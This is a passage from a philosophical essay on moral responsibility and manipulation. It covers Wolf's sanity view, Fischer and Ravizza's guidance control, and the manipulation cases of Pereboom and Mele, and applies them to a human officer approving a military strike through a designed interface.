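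Wolf thinks this holds even if the laws of physics determined Rose's evening, though not if her psychology did. R. Jay Wallace, another philosopher who bases responsibility on rational abilities, suggests that incompatibilists will ask why physical impossibility is less of an obstacle than paralysis. Russell mentions another difficulty, that unknown facts about Rose's psychology may explain why she stayed on the sofa. Wolf concedes that we often cannot tell how hard it would have been for someone to act differently. An inquiry could likewise establish that the officer knows right from wrong in general and still be unable to tell whether fatigue and the layout blocked that knowledge on the night.

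### What people judge about JoJo

Wolf's argument depends on our agreeing that JoJo is not responsible. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker 2010) reports that the authors' students needed a lot of coaching to agree, mainly because they could not believe that JoJo was unable to see that torture is wrong. So Faraci and Shoemaker ran an experiment at Bowling Green State University in Ohio. They wrote three versions of the story, gave each to 30 students, and asked how blameworthy JoJo was on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

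| What the story tells about JoJo | Mean blame (1–7) |
|---|---|
| A sadistic dictator, with no mention of his childhood | 5.8 |
| Raised by his dictator father in a country cut off from the world | 4.77 |
| The same childhood, then a year abroad at 21, where he learns that other leaders respect their people | 4.93 |

The isolated childhood lowered blame by about one point, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.023). But nobody who read that version rated JoJo as not at all blameworthy, and the most common answer was 6. Faraci and Shoemaker had expected the year abroad to raise blame, but it made no significant difference. They suspect their groups were too small to detect one.

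They conclude that Wolf was wrong about what people think before they have a theory, and that the deep-self view does not need a sanity condition. They suggest that the students blamed JoJo because he should have known better, but blamed him somewhat less because his upbringing made it hard for him to learn. They also consider a reply on Wolf's behalf, which is that if a year among decent leaders makes no difference to how much people blame JoJo, they may be assuming that his childhood left him unable to learn from it.

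The experiment shows that most people blame someone less if he had a terrible upbringing, but still blame him. It is weaker evidence against Wolf's theory, because none of the stories includes the fact that JoJo *cannot* tell right from wrong. Students who assumed that he could were not judging the person Wolf had in mind. Reduced blame also fits Wolf's view that slave owners and Nazis are less than fully responsible.

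In *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse*, Zhang proposes that JoJo's history matters directly. On this view, an accountable person must still have the ability to shape who they are, and must at some point have had an unimpeded opportunity to develop and use it. JoJo's indoctrination gives reason to doubt that he ever had one. The officer had such an opportunity at eighteen, when resolving to become more obedient, unless family pressure left no real alternative.

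This seems to raise the question of who was responsible for the self that did the shaping. Zhang replies that a person need not already be responsible for their earliest self-shaping, since responsibility first emerges from it. This avoids an endless regress, much as Hartman's gradual beginning does, but Zhang leaves explaining how responsibility emerges to another paper.

### A process that responds to reasons

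The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza focus on the process that produces a decision rather than a deeper self behind it. They set out their theory of guidance control in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later based their account of human control over machines on it. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, contrasts guidance control with regulative control, which requires that the person could have done otherwise. Suppose a commander was secretly ready to hypnotise the officer into approving the strike at the first sign of hesitation, but the officer approved it without hesitating and the commander did nothing. The officer could not have ended up refusing, and so lacked control over the strike by Dennett's definition. Fischer would still say the officer guided the approval, because the commander played no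 part in what actually happened.

An agent has guidance control of an action if and only if it comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A "mechanism" is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, a reflex or electrical stimulation of the agent's brain by somebody. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book, Fischer and Ravizza begin with a rougher version that requires only weak responsiveness, and then strengthen it. To be moderately responsive, the process must be regularly receptive to reasons, including moral ones, which means that a person acting on it would recognise them in an understandable pattern across many situations. It must also be at least weakly reactive, which means that in at least one situation where there was a sufficient reason to act differently, it would lead the person to act differently for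 that reason.

To test the officer, we keep the same process, with this officer deliberating at this tempo in front of this screen, and add a strong reason against the strike. Suppose the footage had shown twenty children with schoolbags going into the house. Would the officer have seen this as a sufficient reason to refuse? We ask the same about other cases, such as a hospital sign on the roof or a message withdrawing the intelligence. If the officer would count ten children as a sufficient reason but not twenty, the pattern makes no sense and the officer fails on receptivity. If the pattern is sensible, we ask whether the officer would have refused in at least one of these cases. If so, the process that led to the real approval was moderately reasons-responsive, even if no children with schoolbags appeared that night. We can learn what kind of process it was from the imagined cases, just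 as we can learn whether a glass is fragile by considering what would happen if it were dropped.

The test for reactivity is easy to pass. The philosopher Alfred Mele objects with the case of Fred, whose fear of open spaces has kept him indoors for ten years and makes him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred would have left the house if it had been on fire, so he counts as reactive. In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying at home, since his urge is strong but not irresistible. They add that he need not be blameworthy, because being responsible only makes someone a suitable candidate for praise, blame and similar attitudes. They also believe that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a process that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any. This is hard to accept in Fred's case, and an army should not rely on it, because an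 officer who would refuse a strike only if their own child were in the house could pass the test.

Receptivity creates a more serious problem for anyone worried about hidden influence. Suppose hours of quick approvals have left the officer unable to take in warnings on the second screen, though still able to recognise nearly every other reason. The officer's general pattern of recognising reasons is sensible, so the officer has guidance control. But if the only sign of the family was a warning on that screen, the officer could not have recognised the reason that mattered, and it seems unfair to hold the officer responsible for ignoring it. We could require receptivity to the particular reason the person missed, or describe the process more narrowly, as "deciding from the first screen", which responds to far fewer reasons. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no general rule for choosing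 the right description, so the verdict on the officer may depend on a choice that their theory does not settle.

### Making the process one's own

A process could respond to reasons perfectly well and still not be the person's own, for example if somebody had installed it overnight. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a kind of process their own by taking responsibility for it, which has three conditions:

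1. The person sees themselves as an agent whose choices and movements make a difference in the world.
2. The person accepts that they are a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude because of what they do in this way.
3. These beliefs about themselves rest, in an appropriate way, on evidence.

Children usually come to meet these conditions through moral education. A child pulls the cat's tail, sees the cat run away, and gets a scolding. After enough episodes like this, the child expects to have effects and to answer for them. People don't have to go through this again for each decision, because they take responsibility for a kind of process, such as ordinary deliberation, rather than for each action that comes from it. For Fischer and Ravizza, the regress stops when a person takes this responsibility. The officer came to accept a way of deciding as their own, even though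 they did not choose what shaped their character.

Mele uses the example of Phil to show that the second condition has an awkward consequence. Philosophical reflection has persuaded Phil that nobody is morally responsible, but he still cares about other people and acts accordingly. Fischer and Ravizza nevertheless compare him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken. They think he is not a proper target for resentment because he does not see his behaviour as an exercise of freedom. An officer could then escape responsibility by being convinced by Strawson's work. It seems more natural to think that such an officer is mistaken about themselves, or that Strawson is right and nobody is morally responsible.

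### Could taking responsibility be implanted?

If ownership consists in having certain beliefs, someone else could presumably implant them. The philosopher Michael Bratman imagines a neurosurgeon who secretly operates on his brain and gives him a new hierarchy of desires that is harmonious and strongly responsive to reasons. The surgeon has done something wrong, but Bratman points out that she may still have produced a responsible agent.

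Fischer and Ravizza think that a person's history matters to whether they are responsible. They give the example of drinkers who are all equally out of control by the end of the evening, and hold responsible only those who got drunk through their own fault. Bratman replies that such cases show that history matters when a person's decision-making process does not respond to reasons, whereas his patient's process does. Fischer and Ravizza concede that the drinkers do not settle the point, but they find it odd that history should matter only when the process does not respond to reasons.

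Their third condition is meant to deal with the surgeon. If she also implants the belief that the patient is a fair target for blame, he has not taken responsibility, because the belief is not based on evidence. But in the months after he goes home, he will see that his choices have effects and that people thank him or resent him for them. His beliefs will then rest on the same kind of evidence as everyone else's, and it is hard to see why he should not own his process by that time, even though the surgeon started it.

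Parents do much the same thing, more slowly and kindly. They want their children to feel answerable and arrange for them to learn it. Pereboom reports that Fischer accepts the general point that a person can be responsible even if another being intentionally set up the beginning of their life so that they would later act as they do. Fischer makes an exception for direct and immediate manipulation, where the ownership condition fails. Military training lies somewhere in between. Recruits own what they have learned if the training teaches them that their decisions have consequences and lets them discover that this is true, however much the army wanted them to learn it. But if the training drills into them a self-image that no experience could alter, the third condition gives a reason to doubt that the self-image is their own.

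The evidence for the second belief is also disputable. Other people's resentment shows that they treat the officer as a fair target, but Strawson would deny that it shows the officer is one, at least in the sense of basic desert. So guidance control stops the regress at a definite point only for those who already think ordinary practices of blame are roughly fair.

### Responsible without being autonomous

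Frankfurt and Watson may disagree partly because they are describing different things. In *Responsibility and Autonomy* (*A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, ed. O'Connor and Sandis, 2010), Fischer argues that moral responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for autonomy. An autonomous person must also be guided from within, which he describes metaphorically as listening to their own voice.

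Weakness of will shows how responsibility differs from autonomy. People often freely do what they think they should not do, and we hold them responsible for it. If responsibility required acting on one's values, as Watson's early account seems to imply, nobody could be responsible for giving in to temptation. Fischer therefore thinks that Frankfurt was right not to require good reasons for identifying with a desire, at least for responsibility. Acting in line with what one considers defensible is more plausible as a requirement for autonomy than for responsibility.

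Even acting on one's values may not be enough to make a choice one's own. Fischer mentions a "deferential housewife" who sincerely believes that she ought to defer to her husband. She acts on her values when she defers, but it is unclear whether she governs herself. It is also not obvious that she would be more autonomous if she stood up to him while believing it was wrong to do so. The same puzzle arises for an officer who believes on principle in deferring to superiors.

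An officer's responsibility is clearer when they look at the footage, conclude that the strike should not go ahead, and approve it anyway to avoid an unpleasant conversation with the commander. The officer saw the reason to refuse and would have acted on a stronger one. They did not govern themselves by their own judgment, but they are responsible for the approval, and the relatives of the dead could reasonably blame them for approving it when they knew better.

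## Manipulation cases and what they show about ordinary choices

Compatibilists list conditions that make people responsible for what they do, such as acting on their own values or deciding in a way that responds to reasons. Incompatibilists can attack any such list by imagining someone who meets every condition on it only because a hidden controller arranged this, and who still seems not to be responsible. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give the general form of the argument:

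1. A person whom someone has secretly manipulated into an action is not responsible for it.
2. Ordinary people in a deterministic world do not differ from that person in any way that affects responsibility.
3. So if determinism is true, ordinary people are not responsible for what they do.

The manipulated person usually knows what they are doing, so if they have an excuse, it must be that they lacked control.

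Strawson reached a similar conclusion from the premise that responsible people must be responsible for their own character. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, thinks compatibilists can set aside this kind of requirement because it only restates what incompatibilists already believe. Manipulation cases are harder to set aside because compatibilists often react to them just as incompatibilists do, and then have to explain why the same reaction would be wrong in ordinary cases.

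### Pereboom's four cases

In Pereboom's version, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. His desire to kill her is not irresistible, and he endorses it. He would have decided differently if his selfish reasons had been weaker, and he usually takes moral reasons into account. All this is true in each of four cases:

1. Just before Plum starts to think about what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. They know that he will then decide to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done.
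2. Neuroscientists create Plum and programme him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. They cannot control him after that, but the programme eventually leads him to kill White.
3. Plum's family and community train him rigorously to be selfish, when he is too young to prevent it. The training eventually leads him to kill White.
4. Plum has a normal upbringing in a deterministic world. The past and the laws of nature lead him to reason just as selfishly and to kill White.

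Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum is not responsible in the button case, and then argues that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next. The early programming differs from the button mainly in timing, and the neuroscientists do not give Plum more control by doing their work decades earlier. A strict upbringing is a slower and more familiar way of programming someone. In the last case, nobody is trying to make Plum selfish, and many readers will think this is a relevant difference.

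Pereboom answers them by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance. He thinks Plum would be no more responsible if it had produced his selfish reasoning. A compatibilist could say that manipulation by machines excuses people too, but Pereboom objects that the only reason to say so is to save compatibilism. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the first three cases because factors beyond his control determined his action, which is also true in the fourth. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, considers this last inference unnecessary, because if no step between the cases makes a relevant difference, it already follows that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth. But the inference does help against anyone who suspects that several small differences add up to a large one.

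In Pereboom's original version of the first case, the neuroscientists used a radio-like device to produce Plum's every state from moment to moment. Demetriou (2010) argues in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* that if Plum still regulates his own behaviour, the interference is too slight to excuse him. If he doesn't, compatibilists can agree that he is not responsible without excusing ordinary people, who do regulate their own behaviour even if determinism is true.

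Pereboom limited the manipulation to a single press of a button to avoid objections that it destroyed Plum's agency. He points out that a stubbed toe can also make people briefly selfish without destroying their agency. This makes Plum more like the rest of us but also harder to excuse, because we would certainly blame a man who stubbed his toe and then decided to kill somebody for money.

### Sally, Chuck and Ernie

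Alfred Mele, who raised the cases of Fred and Phil against Fischer and Ravizza, devised several of the best-known manipulation cases. In one of them, a man named Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but had mixed feelings about it, so he freely set out to get rid of the mixed feelings and succeeded. One day he stalks and kills a homeless man.

Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth when she went to bed last night. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased her values and gave her Chuck's, but left her memories alone. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. This surprises her, although she never liked him. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon.

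When they kill, Sally and Chuck have similar values and similar abilities to recognise and respond to reasons. An account based only on a person's state of mind at the time must therefore treat them alike. Yet many people judge that Chuck is responsible and Sally is not. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, concludes from cases like these that responsibility sometimes depends on how a person came to be the way they are.

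Mele describes a different sort of victim, Ernie. The goddess Diana, who knows the complete state of her deterministic world and all its laws, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) that will grow into Ernie, who will bring the event about. He becomes a rational, self-controlled adult and, at thirty, does what Diana planned because he judges it best. Many people think he is not responsible, or at least less responsible than someone whose zygote came about in the usual way. Mele is undecided about both Ernie and compatibilism, as Cyr reports in *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*.

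De Marco and Cyr call Sally's case mid-life manipulation, because somebody interferes with a person who already has values. They call Ernie's case original design. Each kind supports a different part of the argument. It is easy to believe that Sally is not responsible, but ordinary people don't have their values replaced overnight. Ernie is very like ordinary people in a deterministic world, though it is much less obvious that he isn't responsible. Pereboom's four cases are meant to connect these two parts by starting with a clear victim and ending with an ordinary man.

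### Holding the manipulated person responsible

Some compatibilists accept that manipulated people can be responsible, a view known as the hard-line reply. Frankfurt holds it almost without reservation. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, he says that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and that the person would then be responsible for what that character led them to do. He reasons that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway.

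McKenna favours the hard line partly because he thinks the alternative only postpones the problem. If a compatibilist points to some difference between Plum and ordinary people, the incompatibilist can rewrite the story without it, and can keep doing so until the manipulated person meets every condition the compatibilist cares about. To prevent that, the compatibilist would have to show that artificially reproducing the causes of a free action is impossible in principle, and McKenna knows of no convincing argument that it is.

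He therefore runs Pereboom's cases in the opposite direction, starting with the Plum of case four. This Plum had an ordinary moral education and can feel remorse or pride about killing White, resent other people, and be grateful to them. Whether such a man is responsible if determinism is true is the question in dispute, so neither side may assume an answer, and an open-minded person should be undecided. If, as Pereboom says, nothing relevant changes between adjacent cases, we should also be undecided about the Plum with the strict upbringing, then about the programmed Plum, and finally about the Plum whose brain the neuroscientists control.

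McKenna claims only that it is not *clear* that Plum in case four lacks responsibility. That would be enough to stop Pereboom's argument, which depends on a firm starting verdict. But someone who is unsure about case four and quite sure about case one has good reason to let the clearer judgment settle the doubtful one. McKenna admits that our reaction to case one has some weight, so his reversal will mainly persuade people whose reaction was already weak.

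Hard-liners also appeal to real people who changed radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts say they did. A man who never cared for children may find, a week after his daughter's birth, that he would give up almost anything for her. We usually still give him credit for what he then does for her. McKenna says such cases are the closest a compatibilist can come to direct intuitive support for the view that manipulated people may be responsible. He suggests that we react differently to Plum because our intuitions developed alongside ordinary practices and are unreliable in very strange circumstances.

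These examples show that an uncontrolled change of values doesn't always excuse what a person does afterward, but they are less helpful for judging Sally. The new father probably keeps most of his old values, and he can use them to ask whether his devotion is making him unfair to other people. Sally can't do this, because the psychologists erased the values that would have made her recoil. A convert who lost every earlier commitment overnight would be more like Sally, but it would also be less obvious that the convert was responsible.

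### Reduced responsibility

A less demanding version of the hard line is that manipulated people are responsible, but for fewer things or to a lesser degree. McKenna once proposed that someone like Sally is just as responsible for her killing as someone like Chuck is for his, but that Chuck is also responsible for having become a killer. According to De Marco and Cyr, Montminy and Tinney propose that the button makes Plum less blameworthy because it makes doing the right thing harder for him. This Plum would kill in most similar situations where he could gain by it.

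These proposals fit Faraci and Shoemaker's finding that JoJo's childhood reduced blame without removing it. However, the philosopher Patrick Todd argues that incompatibilists don't need to show that Ernie is blameless. If Diana's planning makes Ernie even slightly less blameworthy, and Ernie does not differ from other people in any relevant way, then determinism makes everyone slightly less blameworthy. Todd thinks this would refute compatibilism. Two of his critics, Capes and Tierney, reply that compatibilists could accept that determinism makes people less blameworthy, since people might deserve less blame than we supposed and still deserve some.

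### Moore's Body Manipulator

Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, tries to show that the hard line is untenable by starting from a case in which no hard-liner could hold the agent responsible. A mad scientist fixes a device to Plum's arm. When she presses a button, the device contracts his muscles so that his arm rises and his finger pulls the trigger of a gun, killing White. Plum has no wish to kill anyone and watches in bewilderment, so he is obviously not responsible.

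Next, the scientist attaches the device to the motor neurons that control the arm, and again Plum is just her tool. Then she moves it to a part of the brain where the signal makes Plum reason selfishly and want White dead, while also triggering the motor neurons. Moore considers this equivalent to Pereboom's button case. If a hard-liner says that Plum is now responsible, Moore has the scientist move the device back from the motor neurons one neuron at a time, and asks why any single neuron should make the difference.

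He does the same with Plum's mental states. At first the scientist produces only a sudden intention to shoot. Then she adds a selfish desire but suppresses Plum's moral reasoning. Next she leaves his moral reasoning intact but ensures that the selfish desire overrides it, and finally she makes him endorse his desire to kill. Hard-liners would disagree about which addition makes Plum responsible, and Moore finds it implausible that one more intervention by the scientist could make him so.

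The problem with this argument is that a series of tiny steps can add up to a large difference. A man can go bald even though no single lost hair makes him bald. Compatibilists also have a principled reason to care where the scientist intervenes. When she moves the arm directly, nothing Plum thinks can save White. If she instead alters his reasoning, and that reasoning moves the arm, a strong enough objection could still stop him. Moore's brain device blurs this distinction because it also triggers the motor neurons. If Plum's arm would have risen even if he had decided to spare White, his decision was irrelevant, and his situation differs from the one in Pereboom's button case.

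Maria Sekatskaya has built a series of cases that leads to the opposite verdict. A colleague tells Plum something that makes him want to kill White, and he kills her. Surely he is responsible. Suppose instead that the colleague was a neuroscientist in disguise, then that Plum hallucinated the conversation, then that he has a false memory of it, and finally that the neuroscientist produced the desire directly. If none of these changes removes Plum's responsibility, he is still responsible in the last case, which is much like Pereboom's first.

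Moore replies that the two series produce at worst a stalemate, which he tries to break with the test that people are not responsible if forces beyond their control completely cause them to act. But compatibilists deny this, so the test cannot settle the dispute. If small steps can lead us to either verdict, depending on where we start, the steps in Pereboom's series are weaker evidence than they first appear.

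### Bypassing

Philosophers who give the soft-line reply accept that the manipulated person is not responsible and look for a relevant difference between that person and the rest of us. Some say the difference is that a manipulator is involved. Others say it is bypassing, meaning that the psychologists changed Sally's attitudes without going through her capacity to assess and revise them. She can reflect on her new desire in the morning, but only by the standards they implanted along with it.

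On this view, determinism does not in itself threaten responsibility. Suppose Sally had instead read a book in defence of cruelty, argued with it for a year, and slowly come to agree with it. Even if the past and the laws of nature determined every step, she would have used her capacity to assess values at each one. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, makes a similar point against Xiaofei Liu, who argues that anyone who excuses a victim of bypassing must excuse everybody in a deterministic world. De Marco replies that although some people in such a world acquire attitudes through bypassing, it does not follow that everyone acts on such attitudes.

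Natalie's case suggests that bypassing can excuse people even when there is no manipulator. She was as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passed over her house and changed her values in the same way while she slept. She too kills her neighbour the next day, and many people would excuse her. If they are right, our reason for excusing Sally isn't merely that we are focused on blaming the psychologists. An account based on bypassing explains both verdicts, since the storm bypassed Natalie's capacities just as the psychologists bypassed Sally's.

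Bypassing cannot excuse Ernie, because Diana did all her work before he had any capacities to bypass. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, compare him with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that Bernie's zygote came about in the ordinary way. Both men developed their values by living, thinking and making choices. Anyone who relies on bypassing must therefore take the hard line in Ernie's case and say that he is as responsible as Bernie.

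That is a problem for those who feel sure that Ernie has an excuse, but it seems a fairly small one. Ernie and Bernie differ only in what someone else knew and wanted before they were born. At thirty, Ernie can examine his reasons just as well as Bernie can, and no earlier version of him would have been horrified by what he does. A compatibilist can therefore reasonably excuse Sally and Natalie while holding Ernie responsible, if Bernie is responsible too.

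### Carl's snacks

Another of Mele's cases shows, however, that bypassing is not enough to excuse someone. Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. A few times a day he feels a moderately strong urge to have one. He can always resist, but occasionally he gives in. Now suppose somebody secretly flashes subliminal "snack" messages at him, which give him about one such urge a day. He yields to about 5 per cent of these, or roughly nine snacks over the six months.

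The messages bypass Carl's capacity to assess his attitudes, since he has no chance to consider whether to acquire the urge. But Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for a snack depends on whether that particular urge came from a message or arose in the normal way. Either way, it was the kind of urge that Carl regularly resists, and he still had his own commitment to help him resist it.

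Mele's theory explains why Sally's case is different. He holds that a person is not responsible for an action if four things are all true:

1. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The person was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which the person did not consent and for which they are not responsible, suddenly and radically changed their values, so that the action became attractive.
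4. Because of the change, the person either could not bring themselves to do anything else, or could do so only because of new values radically unlike the old ones.

De Marco rewrites the third condition in terms of bypassing, so that it also covers Natalie's storm. Sally meets all four conditions if she was responsible for her former kindness. Carl does not, because his values never changed. The messages alone therefore don't excuse him, though he could still have another excuse. Strawson would say that nobody meets the second condition, but he would not think Carl had a special excuse either.

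Even brain surgery that changes a person's beliefs need not remove his moral responsibility. In a new version of Phil's story, surgeons replace his scepticism with the belief that he is a fair target for praise and blame. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that many readers would deny him that credit. Although the surgery was drastic, Phil would probably have gone to the building site without it.

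People probably acquire many attitudes in ways that bypass their capacity to assess them. If every such influence removed responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything, manipulated or not. Responsibility in these cases depends on how much the influence changed and whether the person still had values of their own to oppose it.

A small influence can still matter for other reasons. Moore describes an actress, Jenni, whom a casting agent will hire only if she sleeps with him. While she hesitates, he slips her a pill that slightly strengthens her desperation for the job, and she agrees. Moore uses the case against the hard line, because it seems wrong to say that she freely consented. But consent may require more than responsibility does, and the agent's demand had compromised Jenni's consent before he used the pill. Likewise, we can hold Carl responsible for his snacks and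 still condemn whoever flashed the messages.

### Manipulation without determinism

Manipulation cases are a problem for libertarians, who deny determinism, as well as for compatibilists, because the same kind of story can be set in a world without determinism. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, who is as kind as Sally was and dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Manipulators change her values overnight. The next day, nothing in the past or the laws of nature settles whether she will kill Peter, kill Pecker or fall unconscious. She decides to kill Peter. Although nothing determined her choice, Paru seems no more responsible than Sally.

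This is a problem for libertarians. If they say that manipulation excuses Paru, compatibilists can say the same about Sally, and then we can learn nothing from either case about people whom nobody has manipulated. If they say that determinism excuses Sally, they still have to explain why Paru seems to be excused too. They could answer that a choice between two murders and a faint is not the kind of freedom they mean, but the philosopher Matt King has constructed a case in which the manipulated person has a good option as well as a bad one.

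Cyr does the same for Ernie. In his version, Diana lives in a world without determinism and cannot be certain of getting what she wants. She gives Ernie a psychology that makes her plan likely to succeed, and secretly steers him as he grows up. Once, she makes him ill so that he misses a party where he would have met the love of his life. She will obliterate him if he departs from the plan, but he never does. He faces several undetermined choices between duty and self-interest, as Robert Kane's libertarian theory requires. If Ernie is still not responsible, Kane's conditions are not sufficient for responsibility.

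A libertarian could insist that this Ernie is responsible because he really could have spoiled Diana's plan. Cyr replies that the freedom to do otherwise would then explain the whole difference between the two Ernies, so the argument would be the old one about whether determinism takes away our alternatives, and Diana would add nothing to it. Cyr doesn't find it obvious that either Ernie lacks responsibility, but he claims that anyone who excuses the original Ernie because a goddess is using him for her own ends has the same reason to excuse the new one.

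Cyr's case is less convincing than Paru's, because Paru's sudden change is disturbing in itself. Cyr and De Marco acknowledge that it is hard to construct a case in which someone designed from birth meets the usual libertarian conditions and still seems not to be responsible. But libertarians, unlike sceptics such as Pereboom, cannot treat manipulation as a problem only for their opponents.

### From Carl to Sally

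The reviewing officer is much closer to Carl than to Sally. Putting "approve" at the top of the screen may make approval slightly more tempting, but it doesn't remove the officer's horror of harming children or ability to refuse. If the officer could see the reasons against the strike and approved it anyway, the layout is no better an excuse than the subliminal messages are for Carl. Natalie's storm suggests that the excuse also depends little on whether a designer chose the layout or it came about by accident.

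The officer is worse off than Carl in one respect. Carl feels an urge that conflicts with his commitment, so he knows there is something to resist. The officer may feel no temptation, just an impression that the strike looks justified. Such an influence is harder to oppose, even if it is no stronger. The officer's best defence is to examine the evidence carefully, which takes time that the commander may not allow.

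Longer exposure could move the officer further along the scale. If months of rapid approvals and praise for being quick wore down the officer's concern for civilians, the officer's values would really have changed, perhaps without the officer noticing. But because the change was gradual, the officer would have had many chances to object while some of the old concern remained. An officer who welcomed the change and tried to become harder would resemble Chuck. To resemble Sally, the officer would have to go to bed dreading civilian deaths and wake up indifferent to them, through no choice of their own.

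This scale measures changes in what people want and value, so it does not cover a layout that hides a warning from an officer whose values have not changed. That officer has a better excuse than Carl, but the excuse is ignorance of the warning rather than a change in values.

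## The difference between being caused and being controlled

The controller regress depends on the shaping premise, which treats influence as control, and the exclusion premise, which allows each decision only one controller. Manipulation cases help test the shaping premise. Diana seems to control what Ernie does at thirty, but a grandmother who taught an officer to respect rank doesn't seem to control the officer's decision to strike. If we can explain this difference, we will know which of the people who influenced the officer also controlled the decision.

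### Why the past is not a controller

In a debate with Dennett, Caruso imagines that neuroscientists put an implant in Elizabeth's brain to make her kill Donald. Elizabeth isn't responsible for the killing, and Caruso thinks that forces beyond our control manipulate all of us. According to *Just Deserts*, Philosophy Now's review of their book, Dennett answers that controlling people is very difficult outside philosophers' thought experiments, and that our past does not control us, whether it was kind or cruel. To control us, he says, it would have to monitor feedback about our behaviour and adjust its interventions. The officer's childhood can't do this, because nothing in it changes if the officer starts refusing more strikes.

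Dennett also rejects Caruso's claim that the way we are is ultimately the result of factors beyond our control. He thinks this is true only of people who never became able to govern themselves. He seems to go too far, because a factor can be beyond someone's control without controlling them. The weather is beyond a sailor's control, but it doesn't control the ship, because it has no intentions. Caruso can be right that everyone's character ultimately results from such factors, but it doesn't follow that anything controls us.

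The regress may appeal to people partly because causes seem to force their effects to happen. *Freedom Compulsion and Causation* defends David Hume's view that we take the idea of compulsion from experience and wrongly project it onto regularities in the world. If Hume was right, a law of nature that links the officer's upbringing to the approval does not compel the officer as a person would by dragging them through a door.

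People can be controllers even if genes and climate can't. The officer's grandmother had wishes and corrected the child for being rude to an elder, so she may well have controlled some of the child's behaviour at the time. The commander and the interface designer have wishes about the officer now. We need a way to tell which of them merely influence the officer.

### Yaffe on tracking

The philosopher Gideon Yaffe compares two people who each grow up confined to a dark room, like Kaspar Hauser, the German youth who said he had spent his childhood in a cell. Someone has confined the first to make him too docile ever to try to overthrow a certain monarch. The second suffers the same confinement and conditioning through misfortune. Both end up equally docile. De Marco and Cyr call them the Manipulated and the Unlucky.

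Yaffe thinks that the Manipulated is less free than the Unlucky, because the manipulator *tracks* how he comes to respond to reasons. If the Manipulated became interested in politics, the manipulator would put him back on course, whereas nobody would stop the Unlucky from developing the same interest, and he might become a rebel. In Yaffe's words, "fewer lives are available" to the Manipulated, even if both men in fact live the same life.

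A hostile plan is not enough for control without the power to correct departures from it. Yaffe describes a monarch who is determined to prevent the prisoner's rescue but cannot make his servants obey, so rescuers would succeed if they came. Yaffe concludes that this monarch does not undermine the prisoner's freedom in the way a competent one would.

De Marco and Cyr use the term "online" for a manipulator who has three features:

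1. The manipulator monitors the victim after the first intervention.
2. The manipulator is ready to intervene again if the victim strays from the intended path.
3. The manipulator could, at least fairly reliably, bring the victim back.

A manipulator can be online without ever having to act again, because the victim may never stray. These features also give a reasonable test of whether the people around the officer control the officer's decisions. A designer who delivered the software two years ago and moved to another job has none of the three. A commander who watches each officer's refusals, and retrains or replaces anyone who refuses too often, has the first two and perhaps the third. The grandmother was online when the officer was six, though she acted out of love.

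But manipulators' being online can't fully explain why their victims seem to lack responsibility. The psychologists who give Sally a killer's values could all die as soon as they finish. They would then be offline, as De Marco and Cyr point out, but most people who excuse her would still excuse her. In partial defence of Yaffe, De Marco and Cyr suggest that very powerful manipulators can do their tracking in advance. Diana considers everything that might divert Ernie and designs the zygote to allow for it, so she doesn't need to watch him afterwards.

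That defence fits the ordinary idea of control quite well. Diana controlled what Ernie would do because she could have selected a different action when she made him. Once she dies she can no longer revise the plan, but her death doesn't undo what she has already settled. She can also be responsible for an outcome she never sees. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?* makes the same point about someone who throws a stone at a window and runs away before it hits. No interface designer has Diana's foresight, so a designer who cannot monitor and correct has only influence, not control.

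### The intervener who never intervenes

The story of the commander who stood ready to hypnotise the officer, but never needed to, is like the cases Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969 to show that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. In the version that De Marco and Cyr use, a neuroscientist secretly monitors a man called Frank and would make him choose a certain option if he weren't going to choose it anyway. Frank chooses it on his own, so she does nothing, and many philosophers conclude that he is responsible.

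Frank's case is a problem for any account that relies only on a manipulator's monitoring and readiness to intervene. The neuroscientist is monitoring Frank and is ready to intervene, and Frank has fewer lives open to him, but he seems to have no excuse. De Marco and Cyr think such accounts are easy to repair by adding that a manipulator reduces someone's responsibility only by actually intervening.

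Frankfurt cases also show that having control differs from using it. By Dennett's definition, the neuroscientist has control over Frank's choice because she could get whichever choice she wanted. She doesn't use it, and Frank's own reasoning produces the choice. A commander who could overrule every verdict but never does is in a similar position to the neuroscientist. Saying that the commander decided on the strike would be misleading, though we might well ask why the commander let it happen.

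### The strongest cause

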